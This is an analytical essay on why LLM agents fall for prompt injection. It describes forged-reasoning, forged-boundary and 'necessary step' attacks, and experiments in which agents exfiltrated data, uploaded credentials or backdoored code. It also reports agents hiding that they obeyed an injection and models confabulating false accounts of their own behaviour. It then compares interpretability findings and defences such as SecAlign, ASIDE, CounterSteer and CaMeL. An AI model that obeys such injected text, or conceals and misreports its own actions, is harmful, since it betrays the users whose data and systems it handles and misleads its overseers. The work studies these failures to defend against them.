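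Forged reasoning exploits the fact that a reasoning model has no separate memory of having written its earlier thoughts. Between tool calls, those thoughts are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. In OpenAI's main example, GPT-Red wrote a search result that began with realistic content and continued in the style of the defender's private reasoning. In this passage, GPT-Red cited an invented policy and argued from it that the defender had to run a command that would send out user data. The defender then referred to the passage as its own earlier thinking and ran the command.

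In a forged-boundary attack, text in a tool result imitates the end of that result and the start of a new message from the user or developer. The attack exploits the model's reliance on markers in its input to tell who is speaking. If the harness stops outsiders from inserting the real role markers, the attacker can only imitate them, and the input still contains enough information to expose the forgery.

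In the "necessary step" technique, a tool result might claim that the user's task cannot continue until the agent changes a setting or calls another tool. The attacker doesn't need to disguise who is speaking. Agents routinely have to act on such claims, because real error messages and installation guides contain them, and developers train agents to get past obstacles. Kurakin and colleagues found Gemini 4 Argon especially good at this.

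### An experiment with forged reasoning

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, compared forged reasoning with ordinary instructions on two large open-weight models. They planted an injection in a business document and asked an agent to summarise the document. One attack was meant to make the agent open a connection that would let the attacker read secrets on the agent's machine. The other was meant to make the agent download a software project, add a backdoor and publish the altered code.

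To write the forgeries, they openly asked each model to do the malicious task and recorded its reasoning. They then planted that reasoning in the document, with and without the tags that normally enclose a model's thoughts. For comparison, they planted the same task as step-by-step instructions, described as a hidden security exercise. The table shows success rates for the connection, then the backdoor, with 50 runs per figure.

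| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, with tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, with tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Ordinary instructions failed in all 400 runs, while MiniMax obeyed its own recorded reasoning about half the time. Illendula and colleagues conclude that the voice of the injection, not the instruction in it, determines whether the attack works. But the recorded reasoning also contained a decision to go ahead and a plan for doing so, so voice may not fully explain the difference. Reasoning from GLM, which was asked to do the same task, worked less than half as often on MiniMax, so imitating the target's own voice does seem to matter. A better control would express the same decision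 and plan in a different voice. The experiment also used only one text for each combination of voice and task, so the 50 runs measure how reliably those texts work, not how often forged reasoning works in general.

The tags made a fivefold difference on MiniMax. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, finds that style outweighs tags when the two conflict. Both results can hold if tags strengthen a forgery that already has the right style. Illendula and colleagues ran a separate test in which the user typed the forged thoughts. Tags more than tripled the success rate on one model and made no clear difference on another. This variation suggests that training affects how much weight a model gives to the tags.

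An attacker needs samples of the target model's reasoning to imitate its style. These samples are easy to collect from open-weight models, but commercial providers usually hide the raw reasoning.

### Failures that capability creates

A few attacks work only on models that are capable enough to carry them out. In one of OpenAI's direct-injection examples, the developer had banned a word, and the attacker asked for the output of a short program that built the word from character codes. A model that could not work out what the program printed would have avoided the word by accident. Some Arena participants used characters that are invisible on a screen, which also works only if the model can decode them.

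Long attacks also depend on the agent's capability. To plant the backdoor, MiniMax had to download the project, edit it, save the change and publish it, and it completed all four steps in half the runs. A weaker agent might have accepted the forged reasoning just as readily but failed at the second step. But a larger model is not always easier to exploit this way. GLM-5.2 is more than three times as large as MiniMax, and it never completed the backdoor when it read its own reasoning.

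Forged reasoning was the most successful strategy in the Arena, although most models ran with thinking switched off. That counts against treating it as another failure that came with capability, even though early LLMs had no private reasoning to imitate. One possible explanation for its success is that models learn in training to trust text in this style and keep trusting it when they are not producing any themselves.

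These failures would support the structural-flaw hypothesis if each new generation became more vulnerable to them. Frontier models show little sign of this so far. In the Arena, attacks that used encoded or hidden text succeeded about as often as the average attempt, and GPT-5.6 resisted better than GPT-5.1 on every direct-injection test that OpenAI reports. Models may simply learn to decode hidden instructions before they learn to distrust them.

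### A rule for sorting failures

One way to sort failures is to ask whether a careful human assistant with the same information would probably have made the same mistake. If so, the cause is ambiguity or missing knowledge, and a new architecture would not help. If the mistake depends on the model attributing a stranger's words to its user or to itself, that suggests the cause is the structure of the model's input. A person who misjudges a letter still won't mistake it for their own thoughts, because the two reach them by different routes.

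Some failures fit neither description. A model may correctly identify text as written by a stranger, have every reason to refuse the instructions in it, and follow them anyway. Either a capability deficit or a training deficit could explain this poor judgement.

Misattribution also does not prove that the design makes failure inevitable. Forged reasoning in a document still follows a marker that opens a tool result, so a model that gave enough weight to that marker could correctly attribute the text to the tool result. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of the forged reasoning in OpenAI's direct-injection test, although it still reads everything in one stream. Misattribution in a very capable model is therefore evidence against a pure capability deficit, but it does not show whether the remedy is training or a new design.

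### What people fall for

The imagined assistant has to be a careful one, because ordinary employees often fall for phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* analysed simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, which sent ten different fake emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. In the median simulation, 10% of recipients clicked the link. The least effective emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients, and the most effective fooled about 30%. More than 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study.

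These figures resemble the repeated-attempt curves for models. If each employee had an independent 10% chance of clicking each month, about 57% would click at least once in eight months. According to SC Media UK's *Research: Awareness Training Shows Common Failures*, more than a quarter of employees failed at least twice, and one failed all of the tests.

Training shown to employees after they clicked on a phishing email reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues that found no benefit. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Models do learn from repeated attacks, as GPT-5.6 did, so phishing is a poor guide to how much training can help them.

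The 10% figure also isn't comparable to an agent's attack success rate. The hospital study counted a click as a failure, while an injection usually has to produce a specific harmful action to count as a success. Attackers can also test an injection hundreds of times on a copy of the target model, whereas the study's emails weren't tested this way on their recipients.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) compares how people and models judge a request. A fast-food worker would refuse if a customer's order included the contents of the till. Schneier and Raghavan attribute this to instinct, social experience and workplace training, which help people judge who is asking and what is normal in the situation. People also have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and think when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan argue that LLMs reduce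 these layers of context to similarities between texts and are "far more gullible than people".

Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the claim that models lack a reflex to stop at suspicious commands is too broad for recent ones. In the experiment with MiniMax and GLM, the agents ignored ordinary injected instructions and told the user about them in about 96% of runs. But when the injected text imitated their own reasoning, they usually didn't mention it and often didn't stop at it.

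Schneier and Raghavan also describe a telephone fraudster who claimed to be a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. The managers were deceived about who was calling and what authority he had, but they still knew that the orders came from the caller and not from their own heads. Schneier and Raghavan say that scientists do not know how much of the models' problem is inherent and how much comes from training.

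### Six documented cases

OpenAI published randomly chosen attacks by GPT-Red, each with the responses of an older model and GPT-5.6. The table applies the sorting rule to six of these attacks, using the older model's responses.

| Agent and task | What the planted text imitated | What the agent did | Likely type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, writing an agenda for a sports camp | The model's own planning | Told parents to pay fees into the attacker's account | Misattribution to itself |
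| GPT-5.1, searching company files | The model's reasoning and a system rule | Sent internal data to an outside address | Misattribution to itself and the developer |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finding a figure in Apple's accounts | A system rule and the model's reasoning | Uploaded login credentials, then answered correctly | Misattribution to itself and the developer |
| GPT-5.4, comparing cryptocurrency tokens | A notice from a test harness | Repeated advice to switch off two-step login | Misattribution to the surrounding software |
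| GPT-5.5, finding a contract document | Automation settings and a tool call | Set up a message designed to extract a secret key | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5, building a web tool | An error message about a missing setup step | Added a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script | Poor judgement, which a person might share |

Four of the six attacks depend on misattribution. All the attacks came from one attacker that had learned to favour elaborate forgeries, so this proportion is not an estimate of how models fail in general. The two GPT-5.5 cases are the hardest to classify, perhaps because training stopped the plainer forgeries first, but two cases are far too few to establish a trend. GPT-5.6 resisted all six attacks, so they provide little evidence about the failures it still has.

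The rule is difficult to apply to the error message because experts could disagree about how much care to expect from a programmer. Programmers often follow instructions in error messages to run setup scripts, and a busy one might not check where the script came from, as a careful one would.

A plausible lie can also make an otherwise obvious injection ambiguous. In Kurakin and colleagues' tutoring scenario, a request to log someone's vital signs is plainly out of place on its own. But if the tool result plausibly explains why the booking requires it, a careful assistant might comply, especially since the action looks harmless. Some of Argon's successes may therefore be deceptions that would also work on people, but counting them would require the texts of the attacks.

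A fair comparison between a model and a person requires that both have the same information, which is hard to arrange. GPT-Red fooled OpenAI's vending-machine agent with invented metadata that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. A human shopkeeper on Slack would see the sender's name, displayed by software that the sender could not alter. If the agent received only text, the person should receive only text too, and might then also be fooled. Invisible characters reverse the imbalance, because the model can read an instruction where a person sees a blank space.

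Some human jobs put people in nearly the same position as an AI agent. A November 2026 post on Schneier on Security describes fraudsters who used a fake booking request to get into a luxury hotel's reservations inbox. They copied genuine refund requests and got fraudulent ones approved. The post argues that telling the staff not to click on links would have been useless because their job was to answer strangers' emails. If an AI agent had approved the same refunds, it would have failed because it had no way to verify them, whatever its architecture.

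Experimenters could give people the agent's full input as a plain transcript, with the sources labelled and hidden characters made visible, and ask what they would do next. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested about 4,000 employees of a financial technology company with phishing emails of varying difficulty. Grading injections in the same way would show whether models and people find the same ones hard. If a model failed mostly on injections that people found easy, ambiguity could not be the main cause of its failures.

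### Noticing an injection and obeying it

*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) describes the common expectation that a reasoning model will examine an injected command, recognise it as an anomaly and reject it. In four of the six cases above, GPT-5.6 does this in its published reasoning, where it labels the planted text malicious, untrusted or injected before moving on.

The older models' reasoning is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 called the text in the cryptocurrency case a "harness injection" and then decided to follow it. It may have recognised an attack and obeyed anyway, or it may have believed that the text came from the test harness, since programmers also use "injection" for text that legitimate software inserts. GPT-5.1 noticed the payment instruction but didn't recognise where it came from. It considered whether the instruction belonged in the camp agenda and judged it appropriate.

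The Arena offers indirect evidence. Its judges scored separately whether an agent carried out the harmful action and whether its reply met the attacker's other criteria, which always included hiding the attack. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action, its reply met those criteria about 53% of the time, compared with 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37% for Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Opus 4.5. So on the rare occasions when Opus obeyed, its reply usually showed some sign of the attack. Opus may not have recognised the attack, though, because an agent could fail the criteria just by reporting honestly what it had done. Dziemian and colleagues found no consistent relationship between robustness and concealment across different developers' models.

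A model's silence about an injection also doesn't show whether the model obeyed it. When GLM-5.2 read its own tagged reasoning in the backdoor test, it never completed the attack, yet it left the injection out of its final reply in 90% of runs. In the connection test, it obeyed 16% of the time and never mentioned the injection, so a user who read only the replies could not have told when it had obeyed.

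A model's account of its own behaviour can also be false. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a thought in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that led it to leave Einstein out of a list. When they asked about the omission, its reasoning in one sample referred to an "irrational bias" that it could not reveal, but its answer gave historical reasons instead. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a small model that was supposed to write a haiku about a quark, but researchers planted antibiotics as the topic. When warned about the true topic, the model invented a story in which the user had asked for a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics.

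That invented correction is a clear example of a model attributing planted content to its user. But both studies interfered with the model more directly than an attacker who can only send an email could, and neither tested an agent with tools. They are better evidence that a model's reasoning can be an unreliable account of what happened than that ordinary injections cause the same confusion.

A more direct test, without relying on the reasoning, is to show a fresh copy of the model each tool result that led an agent to obey an injection, and ask who wrote each part and whether the user would want it followed. If the copy usually answered wrongly, the model would lack the necessary understanding, as the capability-deficit hypothesis predicts. Mostly correct answers would mean that the model has the understanding but fails to use it while working. Greater general capability would then be unlikely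 to help much, and the remedy would have to be training or a design that keeps track of where each text came from.

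## What changes when the architecture changes

Researchers can test the structural-flaw hypothesis directly by changing how a model separates instructions from data while keeping its general ability the same. To choose what to change, they first need to know what inside the model makes it treat untrusted text as a command.

### Who the model takes the writer to be

As an LLM reads, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the text from those numbers. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict each token's role. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, tool result, the model's private reasoning and its reply. Because the words were identical across roles, the probes could learn only how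 the markers affected the activations. A text's "Userness" is the probability that a probe assigns to the user role.

Ye and colleagues found that activations in four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters mainly reflected how text was written, rather than the markers around it. They measured the Userness of real users' messages inside user markers and again inside tool markers. Average Userness ranged from 84% to nearly 100% inside user markers, and from 76% to 88% inside tool markers. Changing the markers made a difference of only 3 to 12 percentage points.

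Position can also outweigh the markers. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text at the start of the input registered as system text even without a marker. A correctly marked system prompt placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

To see whether Userness matters for attacks, the researchers hid one command in web pages that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. The command was to upload a file of secrets, and they framed it in 212 ways, for example by announcing that the next lines came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. In their regression, which also accounts for the role each frame attributed to the command, ten more points of Userness multiply the odds of success by about 1.8.

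This evidence is partly causal. The command stayed the same, so the framing must have caused the differences in success. But a frame that raises Userness may also make the command more prominent or urgent, and that could be why the agent follows it. Ye and colleagues changed only the text, not the activations, so they could not separate these two explanations.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, also tested the link between Userness and attack success, and confirmed it on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B. On gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers he examined. But the injected text usually looked more like tool output than the genuine record beside it did, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a simple account of role confusion. On Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success. Ye and colleagues had included a Qwen3-30B model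 when they moved users' messages into tool markers, but they ran the 1,000 agent attacks only on gpt-oss-20b.

### Attention that moves to the injection

Other researchers have studied attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at the last token before the model's answer and calculated a focus score:

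focus = average over selected heads of (total weight on the original instruction)

The attention heads were selected using 30 random sentences and one crude attack. When the data was harmless, these heads put much of their attention weight on the original instruction. When the data contained an injection, the weight shifted towards the injected instruction, and attacks with higher success rates produced larger shifts.

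The study covered five open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the tests used single-turn tasks, not agents that call tools. The evidence is also correlational, since Hung and colleagues observed attention without altering it. A model has to attend to an instruction to carry it out, so the shift in attention could be part of following the instruction rather than the cause.

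*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares several internal signals on two newer models and separates successful attacks from failed ones. It uses 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts per model. The table shows the chance that a signal ranks a random attack above a random harmless text, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B, successful attacks | Qwen3.6-35B, failed attacks | Gemma-4-26B, successful attacks | Gemma-4-26B, failed attacks |
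|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention leaving the user's task | 95% | 69% | 89% | 64% |
| Resemblance to system text | 82% | 63% | 80% | 76% |
| Probe trained to spot injections | 64% | 90% | 82% | 98% |

Attention and role signals are better at detecting attacks that work, while the probe trained to spot injections is better at detecting those that fail. Perhaps models tend to resist the injections they represent most clearly, or perhaps blunt wording makes an injection both easy to detect and easy to refuse.

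A model can register an injection and still fail to stop it. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A pure capability deficit does not easily explain those turns, because the model had the relevant understanding and did not use it.

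### Changing the activations themselves

Researchers can get stronger causal evidence by changing the activations but not the text. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into the same point in another run and let the model continue.

*Readable Before Actionable* did this with Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo. It paired runs that had the same user task and similar tool results, one in which the injection hijacked the agent and one in which it failed. Copying activations from hijacked runs into resisted runs, at the final token before the agent acted, raised the attack success rate to 65.4%, while various random changes left it between about 6% and 8%. Copying in the other direction lowered the success rate in hijacked runs to 15.2%. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) inserted the average activations from resisting runs into complying runs, which made them switch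 to resisting. Random noise of the same size had a much smaller effect.

These experiments show where in the network the outcome is settled, but not that confusion about the source caused it. A full set of activations carries everything that differed between the runs, including any decision the model had already made.

Russinovich made a narrower change, shifting the activations only along the direction that separates user text from tool text. This changed how often attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, but a shift of comparable size did not on Qwen3-30B. Shifting along another direction, fitted to the difference between obeyed and resisted injections, changed the success rate on both models. He also found a direction that distinguished attacks cleanly, but shifting along it had no effect, with success rates of 29.9% and 30.3%. Role confusion therefore seems to be a cause of successful injections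 in gpt-oss-20b and at most a side effect in Qwen3-30B.

*Readable Before Actionable* found that the internal directions associated with "this is an instruction" transferred poorly between the settings it tried, which included Slack messages and the agent's stored memory. This suggests that models don't have a single internal signal for instructions. A defence built on such directions may need to be fitted separately for each source of text as well as for each model.

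### Reserved markers and fine-tuning

The shallowest architectural change is to put untrusted data behind separate markers and train the model not to follow instructions there. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reserves certain tokens for marking the instruction and the data. A filter deletes those tokens from anything an outsider supplies, so an attacker can only write imitations of the markers. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples with instructions planted in the data, which the model was supposed to ignore.

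*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the markers but also trains the model on bad answers. Each example has a prompt *x* that contains an injection, a good answer *y*⁺ to the user's request and a bad answer *y*⁻ that obeys the injection. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, the method minimises

−ln σ( *b* × [ ln(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − ln(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

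where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *b* sets how strongly the training pushes. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Nothing in the formula refers to where a text came from. The markers are part of *x*, like every other token, and the model may learn to use them or may learn to recognise the planted instructions by their wording. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the SecAlign training examples contained only two simple types of attack. MetaSecAlign applies the method to larger Llama models and adds a separate message role for untrusted data.

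Russinovich trained a SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b and compared it with the original. On two sets of fixed attacks, the success rates fell from 70% and 65% to zero in 161 trials altogether. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 62 to 9 out of 180, although a tight limit on the agent's output length probably cut some attacks short in both versions. The trained model completed about 90% as many ordinary tasks as the original.

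It also resisted adaptive attacks fairly well. One search tried 24 wordings per case to make the agent put the attacker's content into an otherwise legitimate tool call. The search succeeded against the original model in all 18 cases and against the trained model in one, but the training had covered the same kinds of wording. AutoDojo, a stronger attacker that rewrites its injections against the live agent, still succeeded in 47% of banking scenarios.

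More powerful attacks have defeated this family of defences far more often. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign models with full access to their weights. They optimised the injected text so that influential attention heads would focus on the attacker's instruction, and reached success rates of 70% or more in some set-ups. Few people who send a hostile email have such access, unless the agent runs on a published open-weight model. But Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign almost every time with their adaptive search, without needing the weights. The success of Pandya and colleagues' attention-seeking text also adds to the evidence on attention. However, such text differs from an ordinary injection in other ways too, so attention may not be the whole reason it worked.

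If prompt injection is a structural flaw, we would expect attackers to eventually break a defence that relies on a learned marker, because the model still receives one stream and still has to learn how much the marker matters. But such a failure fits a training deficit equally well, since SecPO's different training objective made a model of the same design much harder to break. These defences do weaken the pure capability-deficit hypothesis, because the trained models resist far more attacks without having become more capable.

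### Marking every token

Role markers appear only where a message starts or ends, so a model halfway through a long web page has to carry forward the information that the text is still part of that page. An alternative is to mark each token's role in the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers before the first layer.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second learned embedding that depends on the role of the text. If *E*(*x*) is the usual embedding of token *x* and *S*(*r*) is the embedding of role *r*, the model receives

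*E*(*x*) + *S*(*r*)

With an extra embedding, the same word is represented slightly differently in a system prompt, a user's message and a document. Compared with models without the embedding, this raised the share of cases handled correctly by up to about 16 percentage points on one set of injection tests and about 19 on another. It also slightly improved ordinary instruction following.

Because the network learns *S*(*r*), it could also learn to make the difference small or to disregard it. ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, replaces the addition with a fixed rotation *R* that training cannot change:

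instruction token: *E*(*x*)
data token: *R* × *E*(*x*)

If each token's embedding had only two numbers, a quarter turn would change (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The rotation preserves the embedding's length and the relations among data tokens, so the model loses no information about what the text means. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker who chooses the words still can't control whether they are rotated.

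In ASIDE's tests, models fine-tuned with the rotation separated instructions from data better than models given the same fine-tuning without it. They also resisted more injections on standard benchmarks, even though the fine-tuning included no attacks, and they remained about as useful. This comes close to the test described at the start of this section, because the two versions have the same ability and training. Neither a capability deficit nor a training deficit readily explains why one resists better. The result supports the structural account of present models, but only for small models and mostly simple attacks. MetaSecAlign also looked strong on fixed benchmarks until adaptive attackers tried it.

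However, the mark may not last through the later layers, where the model combines information from many tokens. A convincing imitation of a user could still produce the activations of a real request. Researchers could check this by training role probes on an ASIDE model and moving users' messages into the data. If Userness dropped to near zero and stayed there through every layer, the separation would have survived. If it rose back to the levels that Ye and colleagues found, the rotation would be another cue that style can override.

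### A mark added while the model runs

Russinovich's own defence, CounterSteer, adds a mark deeper in the network without changing the model's weights. For each model, he collects pairs of cases, one where the model followed an injection and one where it didn't, and averages the difference between their activations. When the agent runs, the serving software subtracts a fixed amount of this difference from every token inside a tool result, at a few chosen layers. CounterSteer treats harmless and hostile tool results the same way, without trying to detect attacks.

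He also added the difference instead of subtracting it, which made the models follow more injections. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate rose from 13.5% to 55.8%. This is good evidence that the direction affects the decision and isn't just correlated with it.

The table shows results on 180 AgentDojo cases with fixed attacks. The last column gives the number of ordinary tasks the model completed with the defence on, as a percentage of the number it completed with the defence off.

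| Model | Attack success without defence | With defence | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

AutoDojo's adaptive attacks did better, but the defence still cut their success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. The attacker had only six rounds of rewriting. A different attacker, who knew the exact edit and could calculate how the model would respond to each change of wording, succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

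The count of completed tasks doesn't capture every loss in performance. When gpt-oss-20b answered multiple-choice questions placed inside an edited tool result, its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. An agent that must reason carefully about what it retrieves could therefore lose more performance than the table shows.

The attacks that survived fall into two groups. On gpt-oss-20b, all the surviving AgentDojo attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. No attack succeeded in the other 141 cases. Attacks in the second group don't change which tool the agent uses, but they change a detail of the call, such as the address in an email the user asked for. Searching through mild wordings produced such a change in 13 of 18 cases despite the defence. Russinovich could not predict the outcome of these attacks from the activations before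 the model began to write, but he could once it was writing the altered detail, typically after it had quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning. By then the attacker's words were part of the model's output, where the edit does not apply.

CounterSteer comes closer than any fine-tuned defence to holding capability fixed, because the weights are identical in both conditions and the only addition is a signal that depends on where text arrived. The large drop in attack success is strong evidence that these models already had the ability to resist. The source signal may not explain all of the drop, because the direction of the edit comes from examples of obeyed and resisted injections, so the defence includes a small amount of targeted training. On one set of tests, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the fitted edit and about 19% with a random edit of matched size, but the comparison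 included only six random edits.

The SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b is a useful comparison for CounterSteer because it had access to the same data but used the standard design. On AgentDojo, 9 of 180 attacks succeeded against SecAlign and 12 of 180 against CounterSteer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two defences also did about equally well against AutoDojo. This fits the training-deficit hypothesis, which predicts that a new way of separating data will achieve little that more training of the old design would not. ASIDE's comparison gives some support to the structural explanation, since the rotation helped even when the training was the same. These results can both be right if a source mark is an easier substitute for training on attacks but adds little once a model has had that training. Finding out would require testing all four combinations, with and without the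 mark and with and without the training, against the same adaptive attacker.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

The deepest change takes the decision about what to do away from any model that has seen untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, uses two models and an ordinary program. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short piece of code. For the user who wants a summary of unread mail, the plan might be:

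```
messages = read_unread()
summary = summarise(messages)
show(summary)
```

The program carries out the plan line by line. When a step, such as writing the summary, requires reading untrusted text, the program passes the text to a second model that has no tools. Even if the stranger's email fully succeeds in getting this second model to try to forward the tax documents, the model can only write a strange summary, because the plan has no forwarding step and nobody will add one.

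Many tasks need information from untrusted text, such as sending a report to the address in a colleague's note. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against a security policy and can block the call or ask the user. The idea descends from the keys Hardy called capabilities, which give the system its name.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. These drawbacks are modest, but AgentDojo's tasks mostly have steps a planner can foresee. An agent that has to read an error message to find out what to do next, as programming agents constantly do, would need a new plan at each step or lose much of its usefulness.

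Several risks remain even where planning works:

- False information can still get through. One of the most successful attacks that AutoDojo found in banking tasks was a fake item on a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. The item was data and contained no instruction. Russinovich notes that designs which isolate the plan exclude this attack from their aims. A rule that accepts payment details only from sources the user named would not help, since the user named the bill.
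- The second model can write a false or slanted summary, and the user may act on it.
- Someone has to write the security policies. If they are too strict, the agent will keep asking for approval, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.
- Private data can leak through side effects. If a plan contacts an outside server once for each matching email, the number of requests reveals how many emails matched.

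CaMeL's program will not run a forbidden step, however an attacker words it, so an adaptive attacker will turn to false data and side effects instead. A low success rate for hijacking attempts therefore does not measure the system's overall safety.

The guarantee also reveals almost nothing about the model. Even if the second model obeyed every injection it read, CaMeL would still block the same unauthorised tool calls, because the proof does not depend on how that model behaves. Damianakis and Psounis likewise note that the strongest designs of this kind leave the model's confusion between instructions and data unchanged. CaMeL's success is therefore about equally likely whether the problem is a lack of ability, a lack of training or a structural flaw. It does show that developers can protect the choice of actions without knowing which of these is the cause.

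### How large the tested models were

CaMeL needs no access to model weights, so it could be tested on the commercial frontier models of early 2025. Designs that change the model itself have been tested on a much smaller scale. The largest models had about 13 billion parameters in the experiments with segment embeddings and ASIDE, 70 billion in MetaSecAlign, and about 106 billion in the CounterSteer study. None of these tests compared a frontier model with a copy that separates instructions from data in a new way.

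The small-model results may not carry over to frontier models. A frontier model could gain more from a source mark, just as the larger Llama model gained more from MetaSecAlign's training than the smaller one did. It could also gain almost nothing, if its developer has already trained it to track sources as well as the mark would allow.

A test with a weak attacker could not distinguish these possibilities, because a model such as GPT-5.6 already resists nearly everything in older collections of attacks. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself with 320 queries, it succeeded in 34% of scenarios, which leaves enough room to measure an improvement. If a version of Argon with source-marked embeddings reduced that to 10%, a test with 100 scenarios per version would almost certainly detect the difference. It would miss a reduction to 25% about seven times in ten. Only Google could run this test, because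 it requires training the second version.
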